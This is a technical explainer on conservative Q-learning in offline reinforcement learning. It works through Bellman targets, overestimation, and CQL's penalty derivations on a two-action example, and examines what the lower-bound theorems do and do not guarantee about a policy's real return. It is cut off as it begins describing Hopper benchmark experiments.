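# What conservative Q-values say about a policy's real return

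## Q-values, returns and the reason for lowering them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, from numerical rewards, how to make a sequence of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program trains only on existing records, such as hospital charts or robot logs, without acting. Much of this work centers on Q-values, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from an action. Many offline methods deliberately make these predictions lower than the true values. The best known is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers still see the lowered Q-values in their training logs, but it is not obvious what they can infer from them about how well a policy will do.

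### States, rewards and values

At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to the next state $s'$. For a simulated robot leg, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered since the last step. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

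The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting matters when comparing a Q-value with an episode score. If a robot earns a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 steps, its undiscounted total is 1,000, but its discounted return with $\gamma = 0.99$ is just under 100. A Q-value of 90 may therefore be nearly right even though the episode score is 1,000.

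The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The state value $V(s)$ is the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Both depend on the policy, so the value of the first action changes if the later behaviour does. The critic is the learned function, usually a neural network, that outputs Q-values. In actor-critic methods, a second network holds the policy, and training moves it towards actions with high Q-values. Q-learning has no second network and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

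Critics learn from an identity, the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

Suppose a recorded step takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns a reward of 1 and ends in a state $s'$ with two actions, for which the critic currently outputs 10 and 6. The policy takes the first with probability 0.75, so the value of $s'$ is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 6 = 9$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. If the critic's output for $(s,a)$ is 7 and the update moves it halfway to the target, the new output is 8.05. Q-learning would use the larger of the two next values, giving a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.

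Of the 9.1 in that target, only the 1 is an observed reward. The other 8.1 comes from the critic's own estimate. Using the critic's estimates to train it is called bootstrapping. If a table has an entry for every state and action, and the environment is known exactly, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the table converges to the true Q-values. A neural network trained on a limited sample of steps has no such guarantee.

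### Fixed data and untried actions

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recorded data. In a hospital, it is how the physicians treated their patients. A learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by acting differently in some states, so offline learning is essentially about answering "what if" questions, as Levine and colleagues put it. Some of these questions are about out-of-distribution actions, which rarely or never appear in the data for a given state.

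In the example above, suppose the action with the output of 10 never occurs in the data at $s'$, and its true value is 2. The correct state value is then $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$, and the correct target is 3.7 rather than the 9.1 calculated from the critic's outputs. An agent that learns by acting would soon take the action, see a poor result and lower the estimate. Offline, the data contain no step that would correct it. Training the policy increases the error, because it moves the policy towards actions with high Q-values. As the probability of the untried action rises from 0.75 towards 1, the faulty target rises from 9.1 towards 10.

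During training, the problem is unfamiliar actions rather than unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues point out that the updates evaluate the critic only at states in the dataset. Unfamiliar states appear later, when the policy runs and its actions lead where the behaviour policy did not go.

Nothing forces a network to assign low values to inputs it has not seen. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) points out that a critic that is accurate on the recorded data can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) adds a reason for the error to grow. Neural networks are smooth functions, so an update that raises the values of recorded actions can also raise the value of a similar unrecorded action. That value then enters the next target, which raises the recorded values again.

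### Why the maximum is too high

Picking the largest of several estimates causes overestimation even when their errors average out to zero. For example, if ten actions are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the largest estimate has an expected value of about 1.5388, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

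The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces a short proof and their figures for the expected excess, which is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. The proof starts from the fact that the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the one chosen. On average, then, the highest estimate is at least as large as the chosen option's true value. The excess shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because the estimates then rise and fall together, and when the true values lie far apart, because noise then seldom changes which option has the highest estimate.

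Overestimation does not require independent errors either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered a state in which all $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero. If the mean squared error is $C$, the maximum estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever the source of the errors. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this lower bound is $1/3$.

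Bootstrapping then carries the excess to other states. Suppose every state has ten actions, all rewards are 0, and each round of training adds new, independent standard normal errors to all the Q-values. The true Q-values are all 0, but the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first round of targets therefore averages $0.9 \times 1.54$, about 1.4. The second round starts from values that are already 1.4 too high, so its targets average $0.9 \times (1.4 + 1.54)$, about 2.6. The third round reaches about 3.8, and the average eventually levels off near 14. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it levels off near 152. Real errors persist from round to round and are correlated, so these figures only illustrate how a modest error per state can become a large one.

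Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the same accumulation as a bound. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after round $k$ and $\delta_k$ the new error that the round introduces, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The new error is likely to be large for out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces it there. The researchers demonstrated this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a fixed set of recordings from an expert policy. The trained policy earned negative returns while the critic's Q-values were large and positive. Adding recordings did not close the gap, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause. In a small grid world, they also saw large errors spread from rarely tried actions into regions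 that the data covered well.

Overestimation also occurs when the agent can act in its environment, though less catastrophically. On Atari video games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values that a deep Q-network predicted with the discounted returns that its policy earned. The predictions were consistently too high, in some games vastly so, and scores fell when the overestimation began. In their remedy, Double DQN, one network chooses the next action and an older copy of it estimates the value, so that the same error does not both select an action and inflate its value. However, the copy resembles the original, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists. They trained two value functions, using each to compute the other's training targets, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. Neither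 method provides evidence about actions missing from a fixed dataset.

### Lowering values on purpose

Offline methods therefore need some other protection. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, sorts most of them into those that keep the policy close to the recorded actions, those that restrict which actions may enter the target, and those that reduce the values of out-of-distribution actions outright. The last approach goes by the name of pessimism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives its general form:

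$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the ordinary estimate and $\Gamma$ is a penalty that is large where there is little data. Suppose the penalty is $4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the data. Action A has an estimate of 5 from 400 trials, and action B has an estimate of 7 from one trial. The penalties are 0.2 for A and 4 for B, which lower the values to 4.8 and 3, so the policy chooses A.

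Agents that learn by acting often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, because trying an uncertain action yields information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the sign flips offline because the agent cannot collect that information, so optimism only leads it to actions with weak support. The drawback of pessimism is that B may really have been worth 8. Instead of using an explicit $\Gamma$, CQL adds a term to the critic's training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions.

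Q-values can be lowered too much. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list several successors to CQL that try to correct excessive pessimism about both recorded and unrecorded actions, and propose another. They are mainly concerned that excessive pessimism produces worse policies. It also makes the values harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell from an output of 4.8 or 3 how much the penalty lowered it.

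### Four readings of a value

A reader can take a learned value as an estimate of the return, a lower bound on it, a score for ranking the actions within one state, or a score for ranking whole policies or states. A value can easily be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. One invented example is a critic for a walking robot whose policy always steps forward.

| State | Action | True Q-value | Critic's Q-value |
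|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Step | 10 | 4 |
| Stairs | Wait | 8 | 3 |
| Flat floor | Step | 9 | 6 |
| Flat floor | Wait | 5 | 2 |

Every prediction is below the true value, so the critic gives a valid lower bound. It also ranks the actions correctly in both states, so a policy that follows it behaves well. But it estimates return poorly, with an underestimation gap (true value minus predicted value) of 6 for stepping on the stairs and 3 for stepping on the floor. It also ranks the two states in the wrong order, since the true value is 10 on the stairs and 9 on the floor, but the critic predicts 4 and 6. A comparison of two policies can fail in the same way if one has a larger gap than the other.

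A critic that outputs −1,000 everywhere may be a valid lower bound, but it does not rank the actions. One that outputs 10.1 and 10.0 for actions worth 10.0 and 10.1 is accurate to about one per cent but ranks the wrong action first. Lower bounds also vary in strength. For CQL, Kumar and colleagues claim a lower bound on the state value under certain conditions, but individual Q-values may still exceed the true values.

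Van Hasselt and colleagues noted that if all values are too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions does not change. The same holds if all values are too low by the same amount. Conservative methods, however, lower values most where the data are thinnest, partly to change the ranking of actions. A policy that strays far from the data may therefore receive a lower value than a worse policy that stays close to them.

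### What the critic and the data leave open

Before running a policy, an engineer would like to know its expected return, which is the average of the true state value $V(s)$ over the states in which episodes begin. The critic predicts that average. The question is what an observer who has only the critic and the data can conclude about the return the policy will earn.

Without further assumptions, we can infer very little about a policy's real return from conservative Q-values. Two environments can agree on every recorded step and differ only in the reward for one action that never appears in the data. If that reward is 5 in the first environment and −100 in the second, the same training run on the same data still produces the same critic and the same policy. If the policy takes that action and the episode then ends, a predicted value of 3 is a safe lower bound in the first environment but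 too high by 103 in the second. Training a second critic to evaluate the finished policy would not resolve the ambiguity, since it would learn from the same data. Only a prediction as low as the worst return that the rewards allow would be safe in every environment consistent with the data, and such a prediction is of little use. Any stronger conclusion must take into account how well the data cover the actions the policy will take and how the training procedure lowered the Q-values.

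## What conservative Q-learning proves, in a problem with two actions

When the critic is a table with one entry for each state and action, we can calculate exactly how much CQL lowers each Q-value. A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show what the published proofs guarantee, and that the guarantee can hold even when the values rank two policies in the wrong order.

### The two objectives

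Ordinary critic training minimises the squared difference between each Q-value and its Bellman target. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to this error. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the policy under evaluation, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $T(s,a)$ the target computed from the previous round's critic. Let $\beta(a|s)$ be the behaviour policy, estimated as the share of recorded visits to state $s$ in which action $a$ occurs. Their Equation 1 lowers the Q-values of the actions that the policy takes:

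$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

Equation 2 also raises the Q-values of recorded actions, with the same weight:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\left( \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

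The penalty weight $\alpha$ decides how strongly the penalty counts against the squared error.

In a table, training can set each entry separately, so we can find the minimum of Equation 2 one entry at a time. Within a single state, the terms that contain $Q(s,a)$ are

$$\alpha\left[\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\right]Q(s,a)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(a|s)\left[Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\right]^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is zero:

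$$\alpha\left[\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\right]+\beta(a|s)\left[Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\right]=0$$

Dividing by $\beta(a|s)$ and rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The same steps applied to Equation 1 give $T(s,a)-\alpha\,\pi(a|s)/\beta(a|s)$.

The ratio appears because the squared error covers only recorded steps. A rare action contributes little to that error, so the penalty can move its Q-value far from the target. If the policy takes an action eight times as often as it appears in the data, its Q-value in Equation 2 is $7\alpha$ below the target. If the policy takes an action less often than it appears in the data, the bracket is negative and the Q-value is above the target, by at most $\alpha$.

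### One state, two actions

Suppose that an episode lasts a single step ($\gamma=0$), so that each target is just the reward. A common action earns 1.0 and makes up 90 per cent of the data. A rare action earns 1.2 and makes up the other 10 per cent. The policy under evaluation takes the common action with probability 0.2 and the rare one with probability 0.8. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no sampling error, the two objectives give these values:

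| | Common action | Rare action | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.160 |
| Equation 1 | 0.978 | 0.400 | 0.516 |
| Equation 2 | 1.078 | 0.500 | 0.616 |

Equation 1 gives both actions Q-values below the true ones. Equation 2 gives the common action a Q-value of 1.078, which is above the true one, so it does not give a pointwise lower bound. The state value under Equation 2 is 0.616, still far below the true 1.16. Both objectives also reverse the order of the actions. The rare action's true value is 0.2 higher than the common action's, but its learned Q-value is 0.578 lower.

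The state value comes out too low for every policy that differs from the behaviour policy. To see why, average the penalty over the policy's actions:

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{\left(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\right)^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

The two sums are equal because the penalty averages to zero when we weight it by $\beta$ instead of $\pi$. No term in the second sum can be negative, so $D(s)$ is positive unless the two policies agree. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies $D(s)$ as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, $D(s)$ is 5.444, and multiplying it by $\alpha$ gives the underestimation gap of 0.544.

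$D(s)$ does not depend on the rewards. If the actions earned 1,000 and 1,200, the gap would still be 0.544 and would hardly matter. So someone who knows only that a team trained with $\alpha=0.1$ cannot tell whether the values are slightly or severely conservative.

### The two lower bounds

With a finite dataset, the recorded average reward and the recorded frequencies of next states differ from the true ones. Kumar and colleagues bound the resulting error in a single target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no larger than

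$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in the data for state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and $C$ is a constant that grows with the noise in the environment and the required confidence.

Theorem 3.1 concerns Equation 1. If $\hat{Q}$ is the table on which repeated training settles, then for every recorded state and every action

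$$\hat{Q}(s,a)\le Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(\alpha\,\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}-\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

The sum runs along the path the policy follows after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step the penalty lowers the value and sampling error may raise it. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to exceed the error everywhere, all Q-values are too low.

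Theorem 3.2 concerns Equation 2 and has the same form, but for state values:

$$\hat{V}(s)\le V(s)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(\alpha\,D(s_t)-\varepsilon(s_t)\right)\right]$$

This second bound is less conservative. In the example, Equation 1 subtracts 0.644 from the state value and Equation 2 subtracts 0.544, a difference of $\alpha$. However, the second equation doesn't guarantee a lower bound for single actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accordingly describes CQL's pessimism as a property of the policy's value. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different kind of penalty, chosen to exceed the estimation error of each entry, gives a lower bound for every state and action.

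The raising term in Equation 2 has to use the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any other distribution, there is some policy whose value comes out too high. For example, if the raising term gave each action a weight of 0.5, a policy that takes the common action with probability 0.7 would get Q-values of 0.978 and 1.4. Its state value would then be 1.104, which is higher than its real return of 1.06.

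### When the state repeats

Suppose the same state recurs forever and $\gamma=0.9$. The policy collects 1.16 at every step, so its true state value is $1.16/(1-0.9)=11.6$. The penalty also recurs at every step, so the gap between the true and predicted values grows from 0.544 to 5.44, and the predicted state value is 6.16.

Both Q-values are now too low. The common action has a Q-value of 6.62 when its true value is 11.44, and the rare action has 6.04 when its true value is 11.64. The common action still gets its bonus of 0.078, but its target now includes the discounted future value, which is too low by $0.9\times 5.44=4.90$.

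Without sampling error, an action's Q-value falls below its true value by the penalty on that action plus the discounted gap of the states that follow. The discounted gap cannot be negative, and the penalty can be negative but not below $-\alpha$. An individual Q-value can therefore be too high by at most $\alpha$, and in long tasks with a policy that strays from the data it will usually be too low. At least for a table and exact data, the missing pointwise bound is therefore a smaller practical concern than the size of the gap. For example, 6.16 is a valid lower bound on the true value of 11.6, but a policy with a true value of 6.2 could have produced the same bound.

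### Two policies in the wrong order

So far the policy has stayed fixed. CQL normally improves the policy as it trains, and Theorem 3.5 identifies what the best policy under the conservative values maximises. Let $\hat{M}$ be the empirical model, an environment whose rewards and transitions are exactly the averages in the data, and let $J(\pi,\hat{M})$ be the policy's return in it. The policy that maximises $\hat{V}$ over the starting states is

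$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\hat{M})-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state in $\hat{M}$, counting later visits less. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* by Kumar (2023) restates this theorem and limits it explicitly to tables.

In the one-step example, let $p$ be the probability of the rare action. The conservative value is

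$$1+0.2\,p-0.1\times\frac{(p-0.1)^2}{0.09}$$

which is largest at $p=0.19$. This policy has a predicted value of 1.029 and a true value of 1.038, so the gap is only 0.009. The earlier policy, which takes the rare action with probability 0.8, has a predicted value of 0.616 and a true value of 1.16. Both predictions are valid lower bounds, but they rank the two policies in the wrong order. An engineer who chose between them by the critic's output would give up about a tenth of the available return.

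This is how CQL is supposed to behave. The example has no sampling error, so we know that the rare action is better. With real data, a rare action may look good only by chance, and the penalty makes the policy avoid it. Kumar and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 3.6, that the chosen policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, up to an error term that shrinks with more data. In this example, the behaviour policy earns 1.02 and the chosen policy earns 1.038. The theorem supports using the policy that CQL selects, but it does not justify comparing two arbitrary policies by their predicted values.

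Theorem 3.4 describes the same distortion among actions. For a large enough $\alpha$, the critic exaggerates the advantage of recorded actions over those that it penalises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[\hat{Q}(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{Q}(s,a)]>\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(s,a)]$$

In the example, the behaviour policy's true value is 0.14 lower than the evaluated policy's, but the critic's estimate of it is 0.404 higher. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in neural networks trained on recordings of a simulated hopping robot. They compared the Q-value of the recorded action with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. The recorded action's was generally higher with CQL, but generally lower with a method that constrained the policy without changing the Q-values. CQL is designed to raise the Q-values of recorded actions relative to others, so a recorded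 action's much higher Q-value is weak evidence that it is better than an untried one.

Actual training may also stop at a different policy from the one in Theorem 3.5. Each policy update holds the critic fixed and moves towards the action with the higher Q-value, so it doesn't account for the extra penalty that the move will cause. If training alternates between this update and Equation 2, the example is at equilibrium when the two Q-values are equal, at $p=0.28$. Both Q-values are then 1.02, and the policy earns 1.056.

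The figure of 1.02 is exactly the return of the behaviour policy $\beta$. When the Q-values in a state are equal, their average is the same under any weights, including $\beta$, and the penalty averages to zero under $\beta$. At this balance point, the critic's state value therefore equals the behaviour policy's return and does not show how much the new policy has improved on it. An entropy bonus, which many actor-critic methods add to keep the policy random, would shift the balance.

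### An exact return for a penalised reward

The minimiser of Equation 2 has a simple interpretation. In the proof of Theorem 3.5, Kumar and colleagues treat the penalty as a change to the reward. Written out for Equation 2, the altered reward is

$$\tilde{r}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

In the example, the critic is exactly right for an environment where the common action gives a reward of 1.078 and the rare action gives 0.5. The conservative value is the policy's true return in that environment.

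We could therefore undo the penalty. The total subtracted from a state value is $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of $D(s)$ over the states that the policy visits. To calculate it, we need the penalty weight, the behaviour policy and enough knowledge of the dynamics to work out which states the policy visits. In the repeating example the discounted sum is 54.4, so the total subtracted is $0.1\times 54.4=5.44$. Adding this to the conservative value of 6.16 recovers the true value of 11.6.

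With finite data, however, the corrected number is the policy's return in the empirical model. A table trained on the same records without a penalty would give the same number, with the same sampling error. Adding the gap back therefore turns a lower bound into an ordinary estimate, which may be too high. The correction is still useful for diagnosing whether a low value comes from poor rewards or from distance from the data.

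### The form used in practice

Most implementations use neither Equation 1 nor Equation 2. During training the policy keeps changing, and evaluating each version fully before improving it would be expensive. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the penalty choose which actions to lower. Among all distributions $\mu$ over actions, it uses the one that maximises the average Q-value plus an entropy term, which keeps $\mu$ from concentrating on a single action. The solution is the softmax distribution,

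$$\sigma(a|s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

and the objective becomes

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative of the log-sum-exp term is $\sigma(a|s)$, so the minimiser has the same form as before with $\sigma$ in place of $\pi$:

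$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Now $Q$ appears on both sides, because $\sigma$ depends on $Q$. Solving the one-step example numerically gives Q-values of 1.039 and 0.848, with softmax probabilities of 0.548 and 0.452. The policy that takes the rare action with probability 0.8 has a predicted value of 0.886. Its gap is 0.274, about half the gap under Equation 2 with the same $\alpha$ and data.

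The lower bound also becomes more fragile. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would choose the common action here. Its predicted value is 1.039 and its true value is 1.0, so the prediction is too high even though the data contain no error. Theorem 3.3 excludes this case by requiring the policy to stay close to the softmax distribution. If the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most $\eta$, the state value is a lower bound provided that

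$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\frac{\sigma(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right]\ge \eta\,\max_a\frac{\sigma(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

The left side is how conservative the estimate would be if the policy equalled $\sigma$, and the right side is the most the mismatch could subtract from it. For the policy that always takes the common action, the left side is 1.38 and the right side is 2.05, so the condition fails. For a policy equal to $\sigma$, the mismatch is zero, and the predicted value of 0.953 is below the true value of 1.090.

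Kumar and colleagues describe this condition as requiring the policy to change slowly. In their 2020 experiments, they gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the usual setting. A small learning rate makes the condition more likely to hold, but training code does not normally check whether it does. Kumar and colleagues stated the theorem for every variant of CQL, while Kumar later stated it only for the log-sum-exp form.

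Recovering the true value is much harder in this form. In a small table we could still calculate $\sigma$ from the final critic and add the penalty back. For a robot with continuous actions, we would have to estimate the probability density $\beta(a|s)$, and avoiding that estimate is one of CQL's advantages. The ratio $\sigma/\beta$ is also most sensitive to error where $\beta$ is small, which is where the penalty is largest. Training also only approximates the log-sum-exp. In the 2020 implementation, Kumar and colleagues estimated it in each state from ten actions drawn at random and ten drawn from the current policy. Finally, the formula assumes that each entry reaches its own minimum, which will not happen in a network with shared weights.

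Kumar and colleagues also offered a version that adjusts the penalty weight $\alpha$ automatically during training, using a threshold $\tau$. When the log-sum-exp of the Q-values exceeds the average value of recorded actions by more than $\tau$, $\alpha$ rises, and when the difference is smaller, $\alpha$ falls towards zero. They set $\tau$ to 10 for simulated walking and running and to 5 for robot hands and kitchen tasks. This version outperformed a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 on the walking and running tasks, and by a wide margin in mazes. However, the amount of conservatism in the Q-values then depends on the history of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ may be close to zero at the end of training even if the sampling error is large.

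### How large the penalty weight must be

Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound only when the penalty outweighs the sampling error. In each state this requires

$$\alpha>\frac{\varepsilon(s)}{D(s)}$$

More data reduce $\varepsilon(s)$ and therefore the necessary $\alpha$. But as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, $D(s)$ goes to zero while the sampling error remains, so the necessary $\alpha$ grows without limit.

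If the repeating state has $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1.2$ and 10,000 recorded visits, and we set $C=1$ for illustration, the error bound for one target is $1.2/(0.1\times 100)=0.12$.

| Probability of the rare action | $D(s)$ | Necessary $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.444 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 1.778 | 0.068 |
| 0.19 | 0.090 | 1.33 |
| 0.11 | 0.0011 | 108 |
| 0.10 (the behaviour policy) | 0 | none is enough |

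These figures use the number of visits to the state, as in the statement of Theorem 3.2. In the appendix, Kumar and colleagues use the count for each state and action, which gives a more cautious bound when the policy favours rare actions. The rare action here has a tenth of the records, so its error bound is about three times as large. In a real application nobody knows $C$, and people usually choose $\alpha$ by how well the resulting policies perform.

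It is tempting to conclude that a very large $\alpha$ is always safe. For a fixed policy that differs from the behaviour policy, it is. When training also improves the policy, a larger $\alpha$ brings the policy closer to the data, which reduces $D(s)$ again. The one-step example without sampling error shows the effect when we choose the best policy anew for each $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the rare action | Predicted value | True value | Gap |
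|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.1100 | 1.2000 | 0.0900 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 1.0290 | 1.0380 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 1.0209 | 1.0218 | 0.0009 |

For a fixed policy, multiplying $\alpha$ by ten makes the gap ten times larger. Here it makes the gap ten times smaller.

If we choose the policy with the highest predicted value for each $\alpha$, sampling error can break the lower bound at every $\alpha$. Suppose rewards are noisy and the recorded trials of the rare action average 1.4 instead of 1.2. For the fixed policy with probability 0.8, any $\alpha$ above about 0.03 still gives a lower bound. But for the policy chosen at each $\alpha$, the prediction is always too high by at least 0.02. With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, the chosen policy takes the rare action with probability 0.28, and its predicted value is 1.076 against a true value of 1.056. As $\alpha$ grows, the chosen policy approaches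 the behaviour policy, which has a predicted value of 1.04 and a true value of 1.02.

This does not contradict Theorem 3.2, because the $\alpha$ that the theorem requires rises along with the $\alpha$ used in training. But it means the phrase "for sufficiently large $\alpha$" offers little assurance about the final policy of a training run. The values are most likely to be lower bounds for policies that are far from the data, but they are also least informative for those policies. For policies close to the data, the gap is small, and the prediction is about as trustworthy as the recorded averages.

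Later methods that aim for milder conservatism have the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues cancel the penalty in any state where $D(s)$ is below a chosen tolerance, which leaves no margin against sampling error there. Kim and Oh adapt Theorem 3.2 to a method that learns from several recorded steps at once, and they still require a penalty larger than the sampling error. They also show that too large an $\alpha$ can weaken the guarantee on the policy's quality, because their bound on its shortfall from the best policy contains $\alpha$ multiplied by $\pi/\beta$ ratios, which have no upper limit.

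### Actions, states and networks outside the proofs

Kumar and colleagues assume for the derivation that every action has a positive probability under $\beta$ in every recorded state. If the policy takes an action that never occurs in a recorded state, the squared error does not constrain that action's Q-value there, and in a table the penalty keeps lowering the value without limit. They note that one can clip the Q-values to a fixed range. If the range is wide enough, the result is still a lower bound, but an uninformative one. With continuous actions, almost every exact action is missing from the data. A neural network then assigns values by similarity to recorded actions, and how low those values go depends on the network and on when training stops.

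The theorems also cover only states in the dataset, so they give no bound for a state that the policy reaches only when it runs. Even for a recorded starting state, the lower bound on its value depends on the recorded transitions being representative. If an action sometimes makes a robot fall but the few recordings contain only successes, the empirical model contains no falls. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for such errors on average, at the chosen confidence level, when the action has enough records.

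The guarantees are weaker when the critic is not a table. Kumar and colleagues prove a version for critics that are linear functions of fixed features, but it bounds only the average value over the recorded states, whereas Theorem 3.2 bounds the value of each one. In this version, $\alpha$ must also be large enough to outweigh the error from features that cannot express the true values. A version for neural networks treats each round of training as one small gradient step and assumes that the network responds almost linearly to it, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks. They left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

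Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, gave the first analysis of how much data CQL needs when the critic is not a table. Their result limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, so it does not turn a Q-value into a bound on the return. They also show why accurate values may not be enough to choose a policy safely. In their counterexample, the first action leads to one of two groups of states, and the best achievable return from every state in both groups is 1. The recorded action earns that 1 in one group, while in the other group one of two actions earns it but neither appears in the data. A critic could output the correct value of 1 for all these states and still give the agent no way to tell which group is safe to enter.

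## Predicted value and measured return on three simulated hopping tasks

The proofs mostly do not cover neural networks, so only measurement can show whether a network trained with CQL underestimates the return, and by how much. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the returns that the trained policies earned in a simulator. The predictions were too low on average in all three tests. What we can infer from this depends on how large the differences are relative to the return, and on which states the predictions and the measured returns each cover.

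### The 2020 comparison

The tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motorised joints. It earns a reward at every step for staying upright and moving forward, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The "medium" dataset holds episodes from one moderately competent policy, and "medium-expert" adds episodes from an expert policy. The "mixed" dataset, which later versions of D4RL call "medium-replay", holds the experience collected while training a medium policy.

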